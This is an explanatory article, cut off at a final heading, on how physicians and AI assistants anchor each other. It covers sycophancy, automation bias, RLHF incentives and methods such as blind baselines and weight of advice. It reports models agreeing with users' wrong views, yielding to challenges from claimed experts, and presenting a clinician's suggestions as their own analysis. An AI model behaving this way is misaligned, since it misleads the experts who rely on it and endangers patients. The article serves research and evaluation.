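# How expert users and AI assistants anchor each other, and how to tell the two directions apart

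## How an expert and an AI assistant can anchor each other

A large language model (from here on, a model) learns from very large amounts of text and answers questions in words. Specialists in many fields now use one as an assistant. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey at two US academic medical centres in which nearly two-thirds of physicians and trainees reported using such models. An expert who consults a model may type in her own view of the case along with the facts. Her view can then change the model's answer, and the answer can change her final judgment. Psychologists use the word anchoring for the excessive influence of a view or figure that someone meets early, and in these consultations the expert and the model can each anchor the other. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can use a confirmed diagnosis to tell who was right.

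In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman arrives at hospital short of breath, with swollen ankles and a history of high blood pressure. The physician suspects heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. She pastes her notes into the assistant, mentions her suspicion, and asks for possible diagnoses. The assistant lists heart failure first and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, near the bottom. The physician starts treatment for heart failure and stops looking for a clot, but the patient has one.

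A physician and an AI model can agree on a wrong answer. Nobody can tell from the saved conversation how they came to agree, because four different sequences of events could produce the same transcript.

| History | Her plan before she saw the list | What the model would have put first without her opinion |
|---|---|---|
| She moved the model | Heart failure, no scan for a clot | Clot |
| The model moved her | Heart failure likely, but scan to rule out a clot | Heart failure |
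| Both happened | Heart failure likely, but scan to rule out a clot | Clot |
| Both read the same chart | Heart failure, no scan for a clot | Heart failure |

To tell these rows apart, we need her first answer (the judgment she would have recorded before seeing any AI output) and the model's blind output (what it produces about the case without seeing her view). The transcript contains neither of these, only the exposed output, which is the list the model produced after reading her opinion.

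The direction of influence determines whether hiding her opinion from the model would have helped. If her opinion swayed the model, hiding it would have put the clot at the top of her screen, though she might still have ignored it. If the model swayed her, its list would have been the same without her opinion. If neither swayed the other, the swollen ankles and high blood pressure in the chart led each of them separately to the same wrong answer, and only more knowledge or another test would have helped.

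Agreement that looks suspicious may arise because the expert and the assistant reached the same answer independently. To account for this, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 61 published hospital cases through models with and without a clinician's reasoning attached. They counted as steering only the overlap with the clinician beyond the overlap each model showed without that reasoning.

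### Anchoring and its neighbours

A diagnosis can stick to a patient even when no computer is involved. The Hospitalist's *An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’* describes a patient whose chest X-ray looked consistent with lung congestion on a preliminary reading. The emergency resident ordered a diuretic and handed her over to the night team as a heart failure patient. After that, each new doctor heard the diagnosis before seeing the evidence.

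In their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring, in which people estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually not far enough. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

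The wheel makes for a clean experiment because its number carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is bias. A model's list of diagnoses, however, may be right, and a physician should give it some weight. To establish that she was anchored, a researcher has to show that she moved too far towards the list, not only that she moved.

People can also create their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, apparently because the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. Similarly, the physician can anchor on her own first impression before the assistant responds.

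Medical researchers often study such effects with vignettes, written cases that stand in for real patients. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes one about a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, drinks heavily, and has an enlarged, irregular liver. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, and the cancer history is there to suggest a wrong one. The researchers can test whether its position matters by moving it to the start or the end of the text, or leaving it out.

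Three other terms sit close to anchoring, and writers on the subject sometimes let them run together.

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, define premature closure as no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Anchoring can lead to premature closure, but each can occur without the other. A physician anchored on heart failure might still order the scan that would correct her, or she might stop early only because she is tired. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a study of doctors in simulated emergencies, describes the usual sequence, in which someone fixes on an early hypothesis and recovery depends on seeking further data for and against it. Premature closure hinders recovery by ending that search. Confirmation bias, the habit of collecting only supporting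 evidence, also hinders it, because the doctor keeps investigating but learns nothing that could change her mind. Al Essa and colleagues regard premature closure as a consequence of the confidence that misleading early information creates, rather than as a bias.

Automation bias is following automated advice, or relying on a system's silence, without adequate checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where the user adopts wrong output, from errors of omission, where the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Our physician commits the first kind if she accepts heart failure because it tops the list. She would have committed the second if the list had left out clots and she had taken that to mean they were ruled out. The paper treats anchoring on machine advice as closely tied to automation bias, but anchoring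 and automation bias can each occur without the other. She can anchor on a colleague's remark with no machine involved, or follow a machine on a case about which she had no earlier opinion and no time to form one.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user has said, whether or not the user is right. It is the only one of these terms that describes the assistant's half of the conversation, but it does not cover everything that can go wrong there. Lopez and colleagues use "content steering" for cases where the clinician's own diagnoses or proposed tests appear in the model's later output more often than in its blind output. The model may present the clinician's items as its own analysis without saying that it agrees with her, even when instructed to work independently, which makes the borrowing hard for her to notice.

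A model may also change its answer under pressure because it was uncertain, rather than because it is sycophantic. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question many times before challenging it. If every run gave the same answer and the model still switched under pressure, they counted the switch as sycophancy. If the runs had disagreed, they attributed any extra switching to uncertainty. This distinction is useful, although identical answers across a hundred runs are only a proxy for certainty.

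### Why training can favour agreement

After a language model has learned from text, developers commonly show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to give answers that score well. If the raters even slightly favor answers that share the user's opinion, agreeing with the user can raise an answer's score. Raters might favor such answers because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief.

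Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that bonus changes behaviour. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that endorse it before this stage of training. In their idealised version of the training, that share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are averages of the exponentially weighted reward for agreeing and for correcting answers, and Z is a positive scaling constant. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The formula also implies that a model which almost never endorsed the error to begin with (p near zero) will hardly move. When the researchers scored both sorts of answer with public reward models, agreement earned the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On the others, selecting for reward pushed towards correction. So training on human ratings can teach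 agreement, but it does not do so for every question, and nobody should assume that a given assistant will flatter a given physician.

### Two directions and a loop

Expert-to-AI influence is the change in the model's output caused by having the expert's view in its input. AI-to-expert influence is the change in the expert's answer caused by seeing the model's output. When applied to a model, "anchoring" refers only to the change in output and doesn't imply a psychology like the expert's.

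Influence in either direction is harmful when it moves the expert or the assistant towards a wrong answer, but failing to move towards a right answer is also harmful. If the patient had really had heart failure and the model had first suggested a clot, we would want the physician's opinion to count. For this reason, Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should stay open to expert correction, while a tool for patients should hold its position more firmly.

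The influences can also form a loop. In the third row of the table, the physician has a hunch and means to check it. Her hunch leads the assistant to put heart failure at the top of its list, and after seeing the list she decides she doesn't need to check. She thinks she has two separate opinions, but the second only repeats the first, which later pages call false confirmation. Tversky and Kahneman noticed the general problem half a century ago. People grow more confident when their evidence agrees, even though redundant evidence supports less accurate predictions than independent evidence.

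### What expertise changes

An expert is better able than a layperson to see that a list is wrong. Our physician knows which findings separate heart failure from a clot and can look for them. Al Essa and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which misleading details had no effect on physicians who had enough knowledge of this kind. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists with more professional experience relied less on an AI's estimates.

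But the same expertise may lead the model to give her words more weight. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to exam questions, saying that a person of a certain rank favored a particular answer. In medicine the ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. Wrong endorsements generally did more damage as the rank rose, even though the line never gave reasons.

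That experiment concerns someone else's opinion, but a physician using an AI assistant is stating her own. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) give a reason to treat the two cases separately. They attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming expertise. In three model families, they could suppress compliance with one much more than with the other by altering the model's internal activity.

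The evidence is mixed on whether models defer more to users who say they are experts. In a study by Ping and colleagues, simulated users contradicted correct medical answers from five freely downloadable models. The models gave in to 9.0% of challenges from self-described physicians and 5.1% from laypeople. The rate was 8.2% for medical students but only 5.8% for nurses, so the effect does not simply follow seniority. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found almost no such effect. In seven small, older models, a bare "I believe the right answer is" produced a great deal of agreement, and describing the speaker as a beginner or a professor made little difference. They also found that "I believe" swayed the models more than "they believe", so a physician who types her own suspicion may sway a model more than one who reports someone else's.

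Wang and colleagues used general exam questions, while Ping and colleagues used medical ones with larger models, so both results may be right. Some current models do seem to give extra weight to a medical title, though the effect is modest on average. Model size also seems to matter. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares 20 model configurations under rising pressure to endorse false statements about patient records. The larger models resisted far better than the small ones, though even the strongest occasionally gave in. A hospital cannot predict from these results how its own assistant will treat its own physicians, so it has to measure this.

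The table suggests an order for telling the two directions apart. The researcher first records the expert's answer before she sees any of the model's output, and collects the model's answers without showing it hers. This takes several runs, because the same model can answer the same question differently. The researcher then measures the expert's effect on the model by comparing its answers with and without exposure to her view, and the model's effect on experts by comparing their judgments with and without its output. The loop comes last because studying it requires all of these measurements. If a physician and a model agree on heart failure, for example, the researcher needs them to tell whether the two reached that conclusion independently.

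## What experts and models conclude on their own

Long before they had AI assistants, physicians settled on wrong diagnoses too early, and models do the same when no physician has offered an opinion. Without a baseline for each party (the expert's answer before seeing the model's, and the model's answer without the expert's opinion), a researcher may blame one for mistakes the other would have made alone.

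Suppose a hospital finds 20 cases in which a physician and an AI assistant agreed on a wrong diagnosis. If the physicians would have reached that diagnosis unaided in 18 of them, the assistant misled them in at most two. It failed to correct the other 18, but fixing that requires a better assistant, not protection from its influence.

Experts' unaided error rate is well above zero. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* cites earlier studies in which diagnostic errors affected 5 to 13% of outpatients and 5 to 23% of inpatients. Some AI studies measure the unaided error rate of their own participants. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice.

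### Early commitment without an AI

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, the 2005 paper that defined premature closure, covers 100 errors by internists, drawn from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Thirty-three of the patients had died. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed physicians where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to each error. Problems in the physician's thinking played a part in 74% of the errors, and problems in the organisation, such as poor communication, in 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, but it usually occurred alongside others, since the average case had about six contributing factors. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

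That sample included only errors and left out cases in which physicians stopped early and were right, so it cannot show how risky it is to stop early.

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) instead studied every visit of one type, whatever the outcome. Their sample was 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath, much like the woman in the invented case. Before the physician sees such a patient, a triage nurse types in a reason for the visit. That reason mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and was more open in the rest, such as "shortness of breath".

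The researchers adjusted for the patients' recorded risks and compared visits to the same physician. Physicians tested for a lung clot in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% when it did not. The tests they did run came 15.5 minutes later on average when the note mentioned heart failure. They found a clot during the visit in 0.08% of cases with the mention and 0.23% of cases without it. Within 30 days, the rates of diagnosed clots were nearly the same, at 1.2% and 1.1%. Apparently the patients were equally likely to have clots, and physicians found them later when the note had mentioned heart failure.

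Ly and colleagues acknowledge that nurses do not mention heart failure at random. A nurse might know that a patient keeps returning with the same trouble, or notice swelling in both legs that the database does not record. A patient might also tell both nurse and physician that it feels like her heart again, in which case her words rather than the note could have swayed the physician. The similar 30-day clot rates are the best answer to this, but they rest on few clots. The margin of error allows for a true clot rate about a fifth lower in the group whose notes mentioned heart failure. Even that would be less than the drop of about a third in testing.

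No AI was involved, but the same pattern would appear if an assistant had anchored a hospital's physicians on heart failure.

A randomised trial controls who gets which information. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 family doctors in England diagnosed nine simulated patients. In each case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. The doctors read a short introduction, asked for whatever further information they wanted, and gave a diagnosis. One group worked unaided. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything. The third group gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of the diagnoses their questions had not ruled out, and could then ask more questions and change their minds.

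The unaided doctors were right in 63% of cases, those with the early list in 69%, and those with the late list in 65%. Only the early list reliably improved on no list, and it did so without making the doctors ask more questions or take longer. The researchers explain this by saying that doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds, and these determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. Late advice is then based on one-sided information and reaches a doctor who has already decided. That is plausible, but early advice beat late advice by only four percentage points, with overlapping margins of error. The early list also always contained the right answer, so the trial did not test the effect of a wrong list.

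Doctors in the unaided group, who saw no list, were wrong in 37% of cases, while those in the late group finished wrong in 35% after reading a computer's suggestions. Without the unaided group as a baseline, the researchers might have blamed the suggestions for the late group's errors.

Wrong suggestions can also influence physicians when no AI is involved. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, medical residents received eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and tended to accept the suggestions. Four of the suggestions were wrong, such as Legionnaires' disease for a patient with a different pneumonia. Trials that plant errors in AI advice therefore can't separate the effect of receiving a suggestion from any added effect of its coming from AI, unless they include a group that gets the same advice from another source.

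### Bias or missing knowledge

Reviewers who know that a case ended badly are more likely to find bias in it. For *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues recruited 37 physicians from a professional society devoted to improving diagnosis. The physicians read eight cases and picked out the biases from a list. Half the cases ended in a way that implied the diagnosis was right, and the other half implied it was wrong. The physicians reported 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also failed to agree on which biases were present, scoring between 0.000 and 0.044 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

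This weakens the 2005 finding, because its reviewers knew every case was an error. The label "premature closure" is especially easy to apply in hindsight. It requires that the physician stopped considering "reasonable" alternatives, and the correct diagnosis looks reasonable once it is known.

Other critics think missing knowledge explains more errors than bias does. A physician who does not know which findings distinguish a clot from heart failure has no reason to keep looking, and her records would resemble those of a colleague who knew and stopped anyway. If bias were the main cause, teaching physicians to recognise biases should reduce their errors. The few trials of such teaching have found no benefit, whereas exercises in which physicians re-examine findings that do not fit their diagnosis have helped a little.

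The two explanations, bias and ignorance, overlap. The experiments that Al Essa and colleagues cite suggest that knowledge protects physicians from a bad cue. Ly and colleagues interpret their results as anchoring, but they also propose that physicians improve their knowledge of the findings that separate similar conditions. A researcher measuring an AI's influence can leave the dispute open, because an expert's wrong first answer shows that she was wrong before she saw the model's output, whatever the cause.

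A randomised cue avoids the hindsight problem because nobody has to judge anyone's reasoning. The researcher writes two versions of a case that differ in one detail, fixes the correct answer in advance, and randomly assigns each reader to one version. If one version produces more wrong answers than chance would explain, the detail caused the excess. Because this result is an average over many readers, it cannot show whether the detail misled any one physician. It also cannot show how often such details mislead physicians at work. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* points out that most studies of physicians' thinking have taken place in experiments and simulations.

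### Models without an expert's opinion

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request information one item at a time and give a diagnosis in each of three rounds, which ran from the first outpatient visit to the long-term treatment plan. No physician offered an opinion.

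The models made 7.5 requests on average in the first round and 1.8 in the last. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, and often did not obtain the genetic results that treatment depends on. Models that gathered more information were more accurate (correlation 0.69). This decline in information gathering looks very much like premature closure. If a physician had typed in her suspicion at the start, an observer could easily have blamed her for it.

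Braitsch and colleagues also report anchoring. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right by the third round. But the third round required more precise diagnoses, including genetic subtypes, so a model could improve its diagnosis and still not be scored as fully right. About half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round were also not fully right by the third, mostly because they lacked detail. The 66% therefore probably overstates how often the models anchored on early mistakes.

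The models also differed widely in how often they corrected their early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. A baseline from one model is a poor guide to another, so a hospital that changes models needs a new baseline.

The baseline should also come from a fresh conversation, because a model's earlier answers become part of its input. In a small experiment, Harshavardhan (2026, *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*) followed each question with four neutral requests, such as one for more detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by about three percentage points over the conversation but hardly changed over five separate conversations. Two other models showed no reliable change.

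### One misleading detail for both

A detail in the chart can mislead the expert and the model separately. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT the cases from five earlier experiments with 265 Dutch medical residents. One patient had stomach cancer. The altered version suggested an ulcer by adding that the patient smoked, took anti-inflammatory drugs for arthritis and had a father with a stomach ulcer. Distracting details like these and descriptions of patients' disruptive behaviour lowered the residents' accuracy by 12 percentage points on average and ChatGPT 4.0's by 21.

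In two of the experiments, the distraction came from outside the case. The residents had just assessed a similar patient or read about a similar disease before making their diagnoses. Their accuracy fell by 15 points, while ChatGPT's did not change when it received the same material. Those models are now old, but the comparison suggests that some cues mislead both experts and models, while others mislead only one of them.

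In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar made a larger comparison at Mount Sinai in New York, using 22 models available in June 2026. They wrote 100 cases, each in two versions. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and muscle pain for five days, and the most probable diagnosis is an upper respiratory infection. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. This brings to mind malaria, the "lure", which is a plausible diagnosis that the researchers consider less probable. The task in both versions is to choose the single most probable diagnosis from the same four answers, which include the lure.

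Forty-seven participants answered cases from a subset of 21. The researchers call the participants clinicians, although eight were medical students. The table compares their answers with the models' on those 21 cases.

| Who answered | Lure, without the detail | Lure, with the detail | Correct, without the detail | Correct, with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
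| All 22 models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The models did slightly better than the clinicians before the extra detail appeared but far worse afterward. Every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate among the models, at 53.6%.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They wanted the same settings for every model, and many had no such mode. A physician who leaves reasoning on may get better answers, but the study did not measure the difference.

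The 21 cases were also unusually effective at misleading models. The main panel of 20 models answered all 100 cases. On the 21 that clinicians also saw, the extra detail raised the panel's rate of lure answers from 1.6% to 88.7%. Removing those cases from the totals leaves a rise from about 29% to 50% on the other 79. So 84.9% is not a general estimate of how often a stray detail misleads a model. The 29% is also surprisingly high for cases where nothing was supposed to suggest the lure. Either the models were weak on those 79 cases, which the 47 participants never saw, or some of the official answers are debatable.

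The trip to Nigeria can count as misleading even though malaria can kill quickly and any careful doctor would test for it, because a disease can be worth testing for without being the most probable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before we hear of the trip, a respiratory infection is 2,000 times as likely as malaria, and that recent travel of this sort is 1,000 times as common among malaria patients as among people with respiratory infections. After we hear of the trip, the infection is still twice as likely as malaria. The infection is therefore the right answer to the question in the study, although the man has about a one-in-three chance of malaria.

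If the second number were 3,000 instead of 1,000, malaria would be the right answer, so the objection depends on how strong each detail is as evidence. Physicians on the study team removed or rewrote cases in which they thought the detail made the lure most probable. Nadkarni and Omar cite as outside support the 86.3% of clinician responses that matched the official answers, but those responses came from the versions without the detail. With the detail, only 54.6% matched. Clinicians chose the lure 157 times in the versions with the detail. They gave anchoring on a detail as their reason 96 times, and 52 times they said they judged the lure most probable. The experiment shows that the detail moved the models much further than the clinicians, but it is less certain how much of that movement was a mistake.

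The researchers also tested all 100 cases with an instruction to prioritise common causes and not to treat vivid details, such as travel, as decisive unless they materially change the probability. In the three strongest models, the share of lure answers fell from 50.7% to 25.6% when the case included the vivid detail and from 22.6% to 15.9% when it did not, so the detail's effect shrank from about 28 points to 10. An instruction to watch for rare and serious diseases instead raised the share of lure answers to 73.5% when the detail was included.

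The case set favoured the first instruction because the researchers had excluded cases in which the detail pointed to the most probable diagnosis. They therefore could not measure what happens when a model discounts the travel history of someone who does have malaria. The results also show how much a model's baseline depends on its instructions, so a researcher should collect the baseline with the same instructions the AI assistants will have when physicians use them.

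### Agreement without influence

The clinicians and models at Mount Sinai did not see each other's answers, but they would often have agreed on the same wrong one. If we pair clinician and model answers at random and multiply their average rates, both choose the lure in about 24% of pairs with the extra detail (0.278 × 0.849) and in about 0.03% without it. The first figure would be higher if clinicians and models tended to choose the lure in the same cases. A shared detail can produce agreement on a correct diagnosis in the same way, so the argument holds whether or not the official answers are right.

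Suppose a physician tells a model that she suspects malaria in the traveller, and the model agrees. If the model would have named malaria 85% of the time without hearing from her, its agreement is poor evidence that she swayed it, and also poor evidence that she is right. Even if the model named malaria for every traveller who had it, its answer would multiply the odds of malaria by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Her influence could raise the rate at which the model names malaria by at most 15 percentage points, so a researcher who wants to detect that influence should choose cases in which the model alone rarely gives her answer.

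A cue that exists only in the physician's memory, such as a similar patient she saw yesterday, cannot produce agreement in this way, because it reaches the model only if she passes it on, for instance by typing in the diagnosis it suggested. The triage notes that Ly and colleagues studied, however, can reach the model through the chart. If a physician pastes the whole chart into her assistant, she and the model both start from the nurse's mention of heart failure. The model's blind output would then be free of the physician's opinion but not of the nurse's, so the researcher has to decide whether to remove the note before collecting that output.

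## Measuring how far the AI moves the expert

Researchers have two standard ways to test whether a wrong list from an AI assistant would stop a hospital's physicians from scanning for a clot. In a planted-error trial, they give some physicians advice containing a mistake, give the others correct advice, and compare the diagnoses. In a before-and-after study, they record each physician's first answer, show the physician the advice, and record the final answer. Both methods measure an average effect, but a before-and-after study also shows which physicians changed their minds and whether they were right to.

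With either method, researchers can fix the advice before the expert opens the case. In a live conversation, the physician's suspicion may shape the reply, but advice written in advance cannot depend on anything she types, so if it agrees with her, she did not cause the agreement.

This control makes the study less realistic. The physician can't ask a follow-up question, or point out that only one leg is swollen and see whether the list changes. A real model might drop its mistake when she challenged it, or give new arguments for it. The researchers also decide how plausible the errors are and how often they occur, so the result depends partly on those choices.

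To study how experts respond to wrong advice, researchers can plant errors or use mistakes that a real system made. Real mistakes are harder to interpret because AIs and experts both tend to fail on hard cases, so experts may do worse when the advice is wrong because those cases are harder. Planting errors avoids this problem because researchers can give the same case to some experts with correct advice and to others with wrong advice.

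### Planted errors in medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides the patient's follow-up care. Beside each image they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the sizes of the three groups of radiologists.

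| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large differences combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly without help, right suggestions account for about 20 points of their 60-point gap and wrong ones for about 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. He takes the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how much harm to expect in routine screening.

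In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI and once without, which provides the missing baseline. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that the AI did not influence the most experienced readers.

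An AI can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median detection rate was 39% when the AI missed a cancer, compared with 71% when they worked unaided. A trial that plants only false alarms will not detect such errors of omission.

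Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two vignettes had no AI input and served as a baseline. Others included a model's predictions, some deliberately biased, and the researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see image-based explanations as well.

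The clinicians' accuracy was about 73% at baseline. It rose by 4.4 points with ordinary AI predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with biased predictions. Explanations recovered little of that loss. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, accuracy with biased predictions was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

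Wrong advice from a colleague may do as much damage as wrong advice from an AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some it came from an AI and others it came from a human expert. Sánchez reports that accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels.

### Planted errors in a language model's advice

In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues planted errors in written advice from a language model. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, for a total of 264 cases. Each vignette came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, which physicians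 could consult or ignore, and they could also use conventional references.

Half the physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. The other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

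The main outcome in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) was a reasoning score. Physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders awarded points for each part without knowing which advice the physician had received.

| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
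|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians did worse even though none of them had to read the advice and all had learned to check it.

The averages in the table cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 23 points, twice the overall gap of 11.6. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as we would expect if a few cases went very badly. But a physician who caught one error might have stopped trusting the correct recommendations too, in which case some of the gap came from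 the cases without errors.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so we can't know from it whether the physicians with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group. As Sánchez notes, the trial shows that the training did not prevent the effect, but not whether it reduced it.

Final scores also don't show how a physician arrived at a wrong answer. She may have given up a correct diagnosis because of the planted error, or she may have been wrong already and not received the correction that the other group did. Only her first answer would show which of these happened.

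### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure the change from first to final answer with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 20% and 1 if she had adopted 40%. A final answer of 10% would give −0.5, because she would have moved 10 points away from the AI's estimate.

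When the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero and gives no result. It also gives odd results when the two are close. If her first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 21% and her final one is 24%, the weight is 4, even though a change of four points may mean nothing. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can mask the true extent of anchoring, and use a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

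|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This version doesn't show whether the pathologist moved toward the advice or away from it. If the first estimate is 20% and the advice is 40%, final answers of 25% and 10% both score 0.25. It also doesn't fix the problem that arises when the first estimate and the advice agree. If both are 20% and the final answer is 24%, the score is 0.5, although the pathologist moved away from both.

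When the AI's estimate matches the expert's, she may become more confident and stop looking for more evidence, even though her estimate hasn't changed. A study that records only estimates will miss this effect, so researchers should also record how confident she is and what she plans to do next.

For a named disease, researchers can ask the physician for a probability before and after the advice and apply the same formula. A physician who lowers her probability of a clot from 40% to 10% after seeing an assistant's figure of 5% has given the advice a weight of 30/35, or about 0.86. If the assistant gives only a ranked list, without probabilities, researchers have to count how often physicians switch diagnoses instead.

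A large weight is not necessarily too large. If the expert's errors and the AI's are independent, and neither tends to guess high or low, the most accurate weighted average gives the advice a weight of

s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the standard deviation of the expert's errors and a is that of the AI's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the expert's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, it is 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors gave an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. We can't say whether either group gave the advice too much weight without knowing how accurate it was.

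### How far the AI moved the pathologists

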